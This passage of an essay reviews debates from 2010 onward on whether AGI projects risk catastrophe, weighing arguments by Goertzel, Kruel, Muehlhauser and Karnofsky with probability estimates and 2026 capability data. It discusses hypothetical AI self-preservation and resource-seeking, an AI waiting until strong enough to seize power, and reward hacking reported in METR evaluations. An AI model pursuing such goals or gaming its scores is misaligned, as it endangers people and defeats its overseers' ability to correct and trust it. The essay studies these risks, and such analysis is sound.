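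That objection makes the calculation useful for judging whether a delay is worthwhile. A reader of the other thread estimated that delay means 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year, roughly 0.8 percent of the people then alive. This assumes, in Goertzel's favor, that AGI would end all death the day it arrived. Even then, and counting only people already alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold much further. Although Goertzel's point about his grandmother is a good reason not to wait for a perfect proof, it doesn't justify skipping a year of useful safety work.

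Large stakes can also make expected-cost calculations misleading. In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, a reader cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who had shown that the expected cost of a climate catastrophe may not be finite when people are unsure of the probabilities. The writer Jim Manzi had objected that this reasoning would require people to spend everything on whichever danger they understood least. The reader concluded that uncertainty about AGI was not in itself a reason to spend more on it.

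A better argument in that thread for the likelihood of disaster drew on ordinary programming. Untested parts of a program nearly always contain bugs, so an AGI whose makers have not tested the "not killing us all" part will probably have bugs there too. Someone replied that the machine could fix its own bugs while its makers gradually raised its abilities, but it would have to agree with them about what counts as a bug. One participant recalled a story in which a ship's computer, told by its creator that the goal was to reach the stars, decided that his course for a planet was a mistake and corrected it. The argument gives reason to expect faults in the first version, but it does not show that they would be fatal or that people could not catch them in a weaker system.

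The post that opened the November discussion asked the institute for a formula that would let readers enter their own probabilities. Goertzel liked the idea and predicted that the resulting range of probabilities would be so broad that nobody could confidently say whether disaster was almost certain. He thought this would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

He was probably right about the range, but a project still has to decide whether to launch. If every value of q from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, launching means taking an average risk of 50 percent. One participant accepted Goertzel's prediction and asked a more useful question. If, to most researchers' surprise, his design turned out to be close to producing the toddler, would that make a good outcome for the world more likely or less? A wide range of estimates does not answer this, because the answer also depends on what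 would happen without OpenCog.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in 2011 and began a written exchange with Goertzel the following January. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed that involuntary death was bad and could be avoided with the right technology, and both hoped that people would enhance themselves by merging with machines. They expected AGI this century and thought it could be either the best thing that ever happened to humanity or an existential catastrophe, depending partly on how carefully people built it.

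Goertzel asked the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit it was an intuition. He would accept clear philosophical prose in place of mathematics, and said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Muehlhauser replied that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the reasoning and write such an argument for whatever he still believed. That May, he made a similar admission to Holden Karnofsky, who reported it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

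The admission did more to settle Goertzel's complaint about the institute's conduct than to settle whether disaster was nearly certain. The claim's supporters had been telling him that he would almost certainly kill everyone before they had written down why. But a claim without a published proof may still be true, and Sotala's draft, written within weeks of the admission, showed that they had better arguments than the one about random minds.

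### Whether a very intelligent system can keep a senseless goal

Goertzel and Muehlhauser's main remaining disagreement concerned an imaginary superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, so by his own definition such a machine could be intelligent. He still felt that the goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that the goal might be stupid by human standards, but the machine would have no reason to abandon it, because doing so would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses, a loss by its present standards.

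Goertzel's best reply was the engineering argument that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system would probably rely partly on other processes that interact with its surroundings in complicated ways. Its goals might drift as a result, and he expected drift to remove the silly ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and complained that the institute had none for the opposite view either.

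*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel asked who cared what was possible in principle, and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that the intelligence of real systems is closely related to the goals they are likely to have. If someone built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi, he expected it to eventually pursue something less idiotic. A reader pointed out that people already devote their lives to pi, inventing algorithms and building special computers for it, although evolution never gave them that goal.

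The orthogonality thesis, like Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard, leaves open which goals a particular training method is likely to produce. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, had the suitably modest aim of making people who expect a smart AI to discover the right morality give positive arguments for that belief, whereas Goertzel had offered an intuition.

They also disagreed about instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and self-preservation, which help with almost any final goal. Goertzel thought that AIs would reliably pursue these goals only if something like natural selection had shaped the AIs. Muehlhauser replied that a system able to plan would work out for itself that they were useful. His example was a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, by whatever means necessary. He was right that planning can lead to such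 goals without evolution. But he assumed a machine that plans everything around one fixed aim, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could build a real superintelligence that way.

Goertzel's theory of drift is not very reassuring even if it is correct. A system that drifts away from making Mickey Mouses could also drift away from caring about people. His conclusion follows only if the drift leads towards goals that are good for humans, and harmony with the cosmos does not obviously include such goals. His plan depended on raising an AGI to be benevolent, so he needed drift to remove its bad goals without removing its good ones.

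In his closing remarks, Goertzel wrote that intuition was driving the reasoning on both sides. The institute's supporters felt sure that AGI would kill everyone, and he felt sure that OpenCog could become a benevolent human-level AGI if people raised it properly, but each side could argue only that its view was plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This fairly describes how democratic societies treat new ventures, but it is harder to defend as a rule for AGI, because a failure would also affect people who had not agreed to the experiment.

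## From 2010: Whether the difficulty of building AGI makes a project safe

Goertzel wanted to go ahead because he expected OpenCog to work. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, doubted the Scary Idea because he thought AGI was so hard to build that most attempts would produce nothing, or something weak. Kruel had given money to the Singularity Institute, but in the November 2010 discussion of his post *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, he argued that work on AGI was less dangerous than the institute's supporters believed.

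He spread the argument over dozens of comments. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A full AGI is extremely hard to build, so most projects will fail, and they will usually fail at something other than keeping the system within limits.
2. Intelligence comes with no goals of its own. A machine does nothing unless its makers give it a reason to act, so any drive to improve itself without end has to come from them.
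3. A machine can improve itself only if it can measure how well it is doing, and for that its makers must specify in detail what it should produce.
4. People who understand enough to do all this also understand enough to specify how much it should produce and what it may use.
5. A dangerous AGI is therefore one whose makers got everything right except the limits, and that is an unlikely combination.

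Kruel compared building AGI to writing a chess program. He argued that anyone who writes one is more likely to produce a program that loses to people than one that beats them. For the program to be both superhuman and harmful, its author would have to solve every problem involved in beating human players but forget a simple limit that would keep it from overheating the processors. Kruel expected most AGI projects to produce something slow, biased or unable to improve very far.

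He made the same point about the paperclip maximizer, a standard example in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. He asked why, if its makers can tell it what a paperclip is, they can't tell it to make ten rather than infinitely many.

### Hard to build, and safe once built

The claim that most projects fail is about p, the chance of success. A commenter similarly doubted that OpenCog could suddenly become superintelligent, comparing the idea to the Wright brothers building a Boeing 777. Kruel's remarks about goals, measurement and limits are about q, the chance of disaster given success. His conclusion does not separate p from q, and an example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters.

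Suppose an AGI needs ten difficult parts, each with a 50 percent chance of working, and suppose its limits also have a 50 percent chance of working, whatever happens to the other parts. All ten parts work with a probability of

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

and the dangerous combination, in which the ten parts work and the limits fail, has a probability of about 0.05 percent. Kruel is right that this is far less likely than an ordinary failure. But if the ten parts do work, the limits still fail half the time, exactly as they would if an AGI needed only one difficult part. Making AGI harder to build has lowered p and left q where it was.

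For q to fall as well, success with the difficult parts has to be a sign that the developers also got the limits right. If teams good enough to build an AGI set its limits correctly 99 times in 100, q is 1 percent. Kruel's fourth premise is that the two skills are connected in this way, and nearly all of his argument about safety depends on it. Most of his critics criticized this premise, though few separated it from the rest.

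### Faulty software that people use anyway

Kruel thought that faulty software usually fails to do its job. A commenter replied that it often does the job, but only in perfect conditions, with unwanted side effects, or while taking more resources and permissions than it should. The commenter's example was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Attackers can exploit these errors on a large scale only because the affected programs work well enough for companies to release.

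The projects to count are therefore those whose machines people put to use, since a machine that fails outright stays in the laboratory. Machines in use have passed whatever tests their makers thought of, so any remaining faults are ones those tests missed. These could easily include faulty limits, because a weak machine stays within its limits even if they don't work.

A system can also be dangerous without being right in every other respect. When Kruel gave his chess example, someone answered that "broken AIs, such as humans or chimps, are possible". Another commenter argued that humans are roughly the stupidest animals that could have come to dominate the Earth, since a slightly stupider species would have done it first. Evolution assembled human minds from makeshift solutions, yet humans have wiped out species only a little less capable than themselves. The comparison shows that "everything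 right except the limits" is too strict a requirement for a dangerous AGI, though it doesn't show that an AGI with defects would win a conflict with people.

### Limits on the result and limits on the means

Kruel's critics had argued to him that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources, as Muehlhauser later argued to Goertzel. Kruel was not persuaded. He wrote that a person who wants to lose weight does not consider moving to a place without enough food. That is true, but people reject that plan because they care about many other things. A machine with a single goal would need some equivalent, and its makers would have to supply it.

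Kruel also imagined an AGI whose task was to become faster than any human driver in Formula 1. He wondered how it could be clever enough to learn racing by itself and still overlook the rules. A commenter replied that it could obey every rule and still do terrible things. It could make money on the financial markets, buy the other teams and fire their best drivers, or engineer a virus that halved every human's reaction speed. The rules never had to forbid such a virus because no racing team could make one, and many other limits on people also work partly because human abilities are limited.

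A commenter gave the most direct answer to the ten paperclips by imagining a machine called Clip. Its makers want 100 paperclips, so they program it to ensure that the universe contains 100 more than it did when they switched it on. Clip makes the paperclips, surrounds them with the best defences it can devise, and sends out probes to destroy anything that might one day damage one.

The reasoning behind Clip is easy to check. Say the machine scores 1 if at least 100 new paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. After making 100 it is 99.9 percent sure that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or somebody may take one. Suppose that recounting them and posting a guard would raise this to 99.99 percent. The expected score goes up by

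0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

and as nothing in the scoring counts against the guard, the machine posts it and looks for the next precaution. The figure of 100 restricts the number of paperclips and leaves the effort unrestricted.

Designers can also limit the machine's effort. One participant suggested telling it to use no more than ten kilojoules and to give little weight to failure. Another proposed that its rewards should shrink and its penalties grow as it did more. If each precaution carried a penalty of 0.001 points, Clip would not post the guard, because doing so would gain it only 0.0009. Someone objected that such a machine would still try to gain power to avoid being turned off, but that depends on how heavily its makers penalize it for doing so.

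Kruel was right that people can build limits into a goal, and makers who thought about energy budgets would be safer than makers who didn't. But as his critics said, setting those limits is a separate task from explaining what a paperclip is. The goal must penalize every kind of side effect, including ones the makers haven't thought of. For example, if it penalizes only the use of electricity from the machine's own supply, the machine has an incentive to use someone else's.

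Another commenter found the example unrealistic because people apply for grants to dominate the stock market, defend the nation or cure death, not to make 100 paperclips. The commenter argued that it is very hard to say how much is enough for goals like those.

Towards the end of the thread, Kruel decided that he and his critics had been talking about different machines. They meant a system that already had goals, foresight and the ability to plan, while he meant anything able to learn what a human can learn, including something at the level of a toddler. He admitted that his argument was not compelling against the kind of system they had in mind, but he still expected people to build one only after a long series of weaker AGIs had taught them about the risks. By then he was relying less on the difficulty of building AGI than on people learning from the weaker systems they built first.

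### What to expect if the project does succeed

Kruel suggested that researchers like Goertzel were working on systems much less capable than the ones his critics feared. One of those critics answered that this made the researchers less likely to build an AGI, but had "no bearing on the question of what will happen if they do make one".

A project's own leaders have a particular reason to care about that question. Let B be the value of a good outcome and H the harm of a disaster. Leaving aside what the project costs to run, its expected value is

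p × [(1 − q) × B − q × H]

Since p multiplies everything inside the brackets, it changes the size of the result but cannot turn a bad bet into a good one. If AGI is too hard to build for the project to be dangerous, the project can't do much good either. Goertzel could not credibly have defended OpenCog by saying that it wouldn't work. Nor can a company that promises its investors success credibly tell a regulator that its project is safe because it will fail.

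The size of p matters when deciding which dangers deserve attention. A regulator might sensibly ignore one project with a tiny chance of success, but has to consider all the projects. Another commenter compared AGI with biological weapons. Anyone who dismisses the danger has to argue that no laboratory will ever release something especially contagious, which is a much stronger claim than that a given laboratory probably won't.

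Suppose there are 50 independent projects. Each has a 1 percent chance of building AGI and, if it does, an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The direct risk from one project is

0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%

The chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

and the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33.1%

All 50 directors could say, correctly, that their own project carried a risk of less than 1 percent. If one of them then halved the project's conditional risk to 40 percent, the total would be

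1 − 0.996 × 0.992⁴⁹ ≈ 32.8%

so a great deal of work at one laboratory would barely change the danger to everyone else. If all 50 halved their conditional risk, the total would fall to 18.2 percent. That is a reason to prefer a standard that binds everybody, unless one project's work also changes what the others do.

Real projects buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so when one is close to succeeding, the others probably are too. In every row of the table below, each project still has a 1 percent chance of success and an 80 percent conditional risk.

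| How the projects are related | At least one success | At least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39.5% | 33.1% |
| There is a 10% chance that current methods can produce AGI; if they can, each project has a 10% chance | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| All succeed or fail together, and all are safe or unsafe together | 1% | 0.8% |

Correlation makes the total much smaller, which supports Kruel's argument. The average number of successes is the same in each row, half a project, but correlation makes them occur together. In the middle row, if any project succeeds, about five do. The other projects would also learn from the first success that the methods work, which would immediately raise each one's chance from 1 percent to 10 percent. AGI is less likely to arrive in that case, but people would have very little time to react if it did. One project's extra care would make even less difference, because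 several of the others would probably succeed too.

The 1 percent figure is a guess, and it depends on the period of time it covers. A project that fails this year can try again with better computers, so a low chance of success each year can add up to a high chance over several decades.

### Kruel's list of requirements

Kruel returned to the subject in a 2012 essay, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which listed five conditions that must all hold before an AI can improve itself explosively. Fast self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. It must also be the normal result of building an AGI, and people must develop AGI quickly. The chance of explosive self-improvement is the chance that all five conditions hold.

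A reader who gives each of the five requirements a 70 percent chance and multiplies them gets about 17 percent. This is too low, because anything economically feasible must already be physically and logically possible. If 70 percent is the reader's estimate for economic feasibility, it already includes those two requirements, and multiplying the remaining three gives about 34 percent. The list also leaves out disasters that don't involve an explosion.

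Some of the arguments for the individual requirements are better than the arithmetic. Kruel asked readers to imagine 100 leading scientists and military strategists sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would know far more than the Romans, but once they ran out of ammunition they could not make more without modern industry. An AI would likewise depend on chip factories that cost billions and on the civilization around them. This is a strong objection to the idea that a machine in a basement could take over the world in a weekend. It is weaker when companies are building data centres for the machine because they find it useful.

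The essay also gives a stronger version of the claim about limits. If a company such as Apple built a machine to answer questions, it would want to sell answers to many customers. A machine that seized the universe's resources to make sure that 1 + 1 = 2 would be no use to anyone, so the company would have commercial reasons to make it stop at a good enough answer. Kruel is surely right that the market rewards such limits, but it does so only to the extent that customers notice when they are missing. No customer has yet had reason to notice a missing limit that matters only once the machine is far more capable.

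Kruel also assumed that a company would notice problems with its AI in advance. An AI that improved itself safely would have to understand its own workings well enough to predict what its successors would do, and he thought its makers could use the same methods to predict what the AI would do. He wrote that "lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection."

### The two bullseyes

Later sceptics made a version of the argument that didn't assume the makers would be good at setting limits. They said that to cause human extinction, an AGI would need both goals that are unsafe for people and the abilities to defeat all of humanity. Yudkowsky and his allies had concentrated on how few possible minds have safe goals. The sceptics answered that very few have the necessary abilities either. They argued that every human being is a general intelligence, yet none of the eight billion alive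 can conquer the world.

The sceptics' main argument is that weak and faulty systems will come first. If one of them has dangerous goals and acts on them, it fails publicly, perhaps after doing great harm. Governments then tighten their rules, companies watch their systems more closely, and more money goes into safety. The next dangerous system is more capable, but people are better prepared for it, and humanity survives if its defences improve faster than the systems do.

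The sceptics argued that early systems would be so faulty because developers fix the defects that hurt a system's performance at its job and have little reason to find the others. Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories that didn't harm his chess. Similarly, an AI that writes superb software could be hopeless at taking over a country.

This is plausible, but the same process would leave faulty limits in place if they did not interfere with the work. Developers also want systems that can plan, persuade people, find weaknesses in computer networks and run large organizations. Those skills overlap with the skills needed to seize power far more than skill at chess does, and general-purpose models have tended to improve at many things at once.

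A dangerous system might also wait until it was strong enough to win. The sceptics replied that waiting is risky for the system too, because a more powerful AI with different goals may arrive first. An AI with a 10 percent chance of winning today should wait if it expects better odds next year, but act now if it expects a rival to block it by then. How often early systems would reveal that they are dangerous therefore depends on how they judge the competition, which is hard for people to predict.

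### What learning from data did to the premises

Kruel and most of his critics imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine. Today's developers train neural networks instead. They show a network an enormous amount of text and adjust billions of numbers in it until it predicts the next word well. Then they train it further by rewarding good answers and successful actions. They choose the data and rewards but don't specify what makes a proof or program good, and the network develops many abilities that nobody listed in advance.

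That counts against the premise that self-improvement needs a detailed account of the desired output. But Kruel was right that improvement needs some measure of success. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

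A measure of success can be good enough to produce a capable system without setting any limits on how the system succeeds. For example, a check on whether a program passes its tests does not examine how the model got it to pass. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for this reason, people search the results for "reward hacks", in which a model earns the score without doing the task as intended, before METR publishes a figure. The models in those cases were skilled enough to find a loophole that their developers had not managed to rule out.

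Kruel's confidence in inspection has held up worst. Developers can look at every number in a neural network, but they can't read the numbers like a program, and nobody can reliably predict from them what the network will do in a new situation.

### How hard AGI looks in 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually much shorter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

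Forecasters who follow the field closely have had trouble predicting its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. November's 27 hours were close to her original guess, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

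The exact figures are uncertain. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. A systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The claim that abilities are growing very fast is therefore more secure than any estimate of their current level.

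Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. On this evidence, the horizon for real research at OpenAI is closer to three hours than to 27. The writer Ramez Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening.

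Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. It is a weaker reason to think that the difficulty of AGI will keep the world safe for long, because the success rate at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months on the messy tasks as well.

### Capable systems with elementary faults

Kruel's chess example relies on the idea that people who solve the hard problems will rarely fail an easy one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested something close to this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

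The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on repeated attempts and on all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also notes significant progress over the previous six months.

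In the same month, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A developer can evidently solve extraordinarily hard problems and still leave its models with faults in tasks a child can do. The exam did not test whether models respect limits, and a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still keep to a spending cap. But Kruel's argument depends on success at the hard parts being strong evidence of success at the rest, which it is not for systems that learn from data.

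Claude's proof also slightly supports Kruel's position. Muehlhauser had imagined a machine that sought resources and protected itself in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but the first AI to solve it did so by working on the mathematics with a person guiding it. This shows that an AI can pursue a hard goal without trying to grab resources, though one case is little evidence about how a more powerful system with fewer restrictions would behave.

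The same unreliability supports the argument from the two bullseyes. If a plan has 100 steps, any mistake is fatal, and a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time, the plan works about once in 20 attempts. A faulty system that tried to seize power would probably fail. But this calculation overstates humanity's safety if the system can notice and correct its mistakes, as models must often do to finish tasks that take a person a day or more. Reliability also varies greatly between tasks. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A system like that would be dependable at some steps of a plan and hopeless at others, so its average reliability is little help in predicting which attempts would fail.

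### Self-improvement without the urge

Kruel thought the drive to improve itself would be one of the hardest things to build into a machine. Nobody has needed to build it in, because people want better models and give AI research to the models they have. METR examined the results at Anthropic in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, so outsiders cannot judge how long it will last.

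People remain central to the process. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35 percent of those for launching one and 25 percent of those for writing the software that runs finished models. This is closer to the gradual development Kruel expected than to a machine rewriting itself overnight. It has come without the special insight that he thought self-improvement would require, and from which the builders were supposed to learn how to set limits.

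In 2010 an outsider could reasonably have given OpenCog a 1 percent chance of success. If its conditional risk was 80 percent, its direct risk was 0.8 percent. Suppose a leading company in 2026 has a 50 percent chance of building AGI and has reduced its conditional risk to 10 percent through safety work. Its direct risk is 5 percent, about six times OpenCog's, even though the company is much more careful.

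## 2010–2015: Whether building early systems teaches how to make later ones safe

By the end of the November 2010 thread, Kruel based his case on the weak AGIs he expected people to build first. Another commenter thought these systems would probably do no harm themselves but were dangerous because, like faster computer chips, each would bring a strong AGI a little closer. Kruel answered that each step also teaches people something about the nature of AI, which could help them design a friendly one. He asked how far this understanding outweighed the danger.

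A commenter who had thought the same for about a year and a half replied that a Friendly AI has to be a strong AGI, so its makers must learn how to build one. But the commenter argued that this knowledge is dangerous until people know where to get the machine's goals, which they cannot learn by studying capable AGIs. The commenter thought a team could quite plausibly build a strong AGI "without getting the slightest clue about how to define Friendly goal", in which case its work would have increased the danger and taught nobody anything about safety.

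Goertzel's definition of intelligence lends this reply some support. In their dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel discuss a way of thinking that strictly separates an AI's goal from its methods of achieving it, and Goertzel said he was using this way of thinking to guide his practical work. If goals and methods are separate, a team can master the methods and remain ignorant about the goals. Still, the reply goes too far as a general rule. A team that teaches a machine by example will at least find out which examples the machine gets wrong. Building early systems probably teaches something about safety, so the dispute is about how much it teaches and whether the lessons still apply when the systems become stronger.

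### Goertzel's programme

Goertzel had given his own answer a few weeks earlier. His essay for the IEET proposes four steps:

1. Build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study them experimentally, looking at their ethics as well as their ability to think.
3. Use the results, together with conceptual work, to arrive at a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
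4. Decide collectively what to do next: build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies.

He thought most AI researchers would find this sensible. He also thought that people at the fourth step would know far more than anyone did in 2010, whatever they chose, and that theory would come from experiments, as in other sciences.

The plan depends on people being able to do the experiments before the systems become dangerous. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Goertzel expected the theory to emerge from systems that were fairly advanced but well below the level of a smart computer scientist, at which he thought a hard takeoff became extremely likely. Another participant asked whether anyone had good evidence about where that threshold lay, and nobody did. One commenter compared AGI research to the work of the Wright brothers,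 who learned how to approach the problem only once they had started building aeroplanes. Another compared it to building a nuclear power plant without knowing where critical mass is, and perhaps without any overheating to warn the engineers that they were close. The two comparisons differ in how many people a failed experiment could harm, since a glider crash would kill at most its pilot.

The fourth step has a different weakness. Goertzel listed a pause as one of the choices, but in the same essay he wrote that humanity was "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he was right, people would continue developing AGI even if the experiments showed it was too dangerous. He also granted that "nasty people" might take the early systems and misuse them, or hurriedly turn them into a superhuman AI that did terrible things of its own accord. He worried about this more than about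 a hard takeoff, yet his first step would create the systems these people could take.

Goertzel and Joel Pitt, a collaborator on OpenCog, made the programme more specific in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They doubted that anybody could guarantee friendliness and looked for ways to make it more likely. They proposed that developers design an AGI to absorb ethical knowledge, teach it ethics in stages that suit its development, and give it a stable hierarchy of goals. They also wanted the AGI to have close links to people and the internet, help people who disagree find common ground, and develop in a supportive community of other AGIs. They thought self-improvement should start slowly, with a great deal of human involvement, and that the theory of AGI ethics should advance in step with the software.

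Goertzel and Pitt's ninth proposal was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before better technology let people with little interest in ethics build it by brute force. Yudkowsky shared this worry about cheap computing power and had concluded that the theory was urgent. Goertzel and Pitt thought it was also urgent to build systems, because they did not expect the theory to get far otherwise.

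Publishing the code makes a slow start hard to enforce, since anyone can copy the program and skip the human involvement. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, acknowledged that people could privately turn open-source AGI into killer robots or an evil superintelligence. He thought openness would let a project draw on the technical and moral insight of the whole world instead of a small, self-selected group. He also guessed that several AGIs in different places would keep one another in balance, though he called this open to debate.

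### Karnofsky's tools

People outside both camps also doubted that a theory could come first. On 10 May 2011, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute by telephone with Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later. In the edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn wanted the institute to develop safety tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that shut an AGI down if it behaves in ways its makers don't expect. Karnofsky compared this to trying to design Facebook before anybody used the internet, or even before there were computers.

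Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10 percent or more. He said this felt like having a terminal disease, so even badly timed work was better than none, and he compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would most likely not apply to what happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look different from what people imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not help the bomb squad by thinking up suggestions.

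This is a good argument that safety research becomes more productive once there are systems to study, but it does not show that those systems will arrive long enough before the dangerous ones. Tallinn's reply depends on early work taking few resources, as it did in 2011, when only a handful of people were doing it.

Karnofsky developed his criticism the following year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its friendliness. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers still find errors in their security proofs, or in the underlying definitions of security, after decades of practice. Karnofsky added that an AGI could have the right goals but a faulty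 model of the world, and that the fault might not appear until the AGI had greatly changed its surroundings. He wrote that, in his experience, complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that switching on such an AGI would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

The theory-first camp left some room for testing. A commenter in *Is designing “consider the designer’s ideals” in an AI difficult?* argued that designers should make an AI correct on strong theoretical grounds, then test the theory's assumptions wherever they expect to be able to. Engineers treat bridges in much the same way. But Karnofsky worried about mistaken assumptions that nobody would think to check, and those usually come to light when something goes wrong.

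Karnofsky proposed to get the feedback from what he called tool AI. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows people the result, with the likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, recommends a route, and the driver can reject it or ask for another. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way, because most software already did.

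This would let developers proceed in small steps. If the tool needed more data, it would recommend how to collect it, and people would review the recommendation. They could drop a particular review once experience showed it was unnecessary. Karnofsky also thought people could test any set of goals they were considering for an agent by asking a tool what an agent with those goals would do. He thought the tool might help so much with the theory of friendliness that all earlier work on the subject would become irrelevant.

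Such a test is not fully independent, because the tool can only predict the agent's actions using its own model of the world. If that model is faulty, which was one of Karnofsky's own examples of how an AGI might fail, the agent can pass the test and still cause a disaster. People would need to check the tool's predictions against real events, which they could do safely for small matters but not for the actions of a superintelligence.

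### The answers to Karnofsky

Tallinn had already raised two objections in 2011. The first, in the transcript of the telephone call, was that the calculation itself must be safe, since a machine might turn the planet into computer hardware to work out or check its answer. In the emails that followed, Karnofsky replied that he meant a program that applies a fixed procedure to its existing data, on its existing hardware, and prints a prediction. This answers the objection for such a program but leaves open whether people could build an AGI that way.

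Tallinn's second objection, made by email, was that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could write a trivial program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and then performs it. His example was a program that queries the tool about which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to gain control of the world. He thought connecting Google Maps to a car, so that it did the driving, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies now run driverless taxis, and AI developers compete to sell agents that work for hours without supervision. Karnofsky was wrong about the temptation, which matters to his argument because a tool gives people time to learn only until they turn it into an agent.

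Some expected people to build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and would be just as likely to ignore a theory of friendliness, so security measures would help more than theory. This argument is persuasive when applied to a reckless programmer, but less so when applied to a company that builds agents to meet customer demand and would gladly use a safety method that worked.

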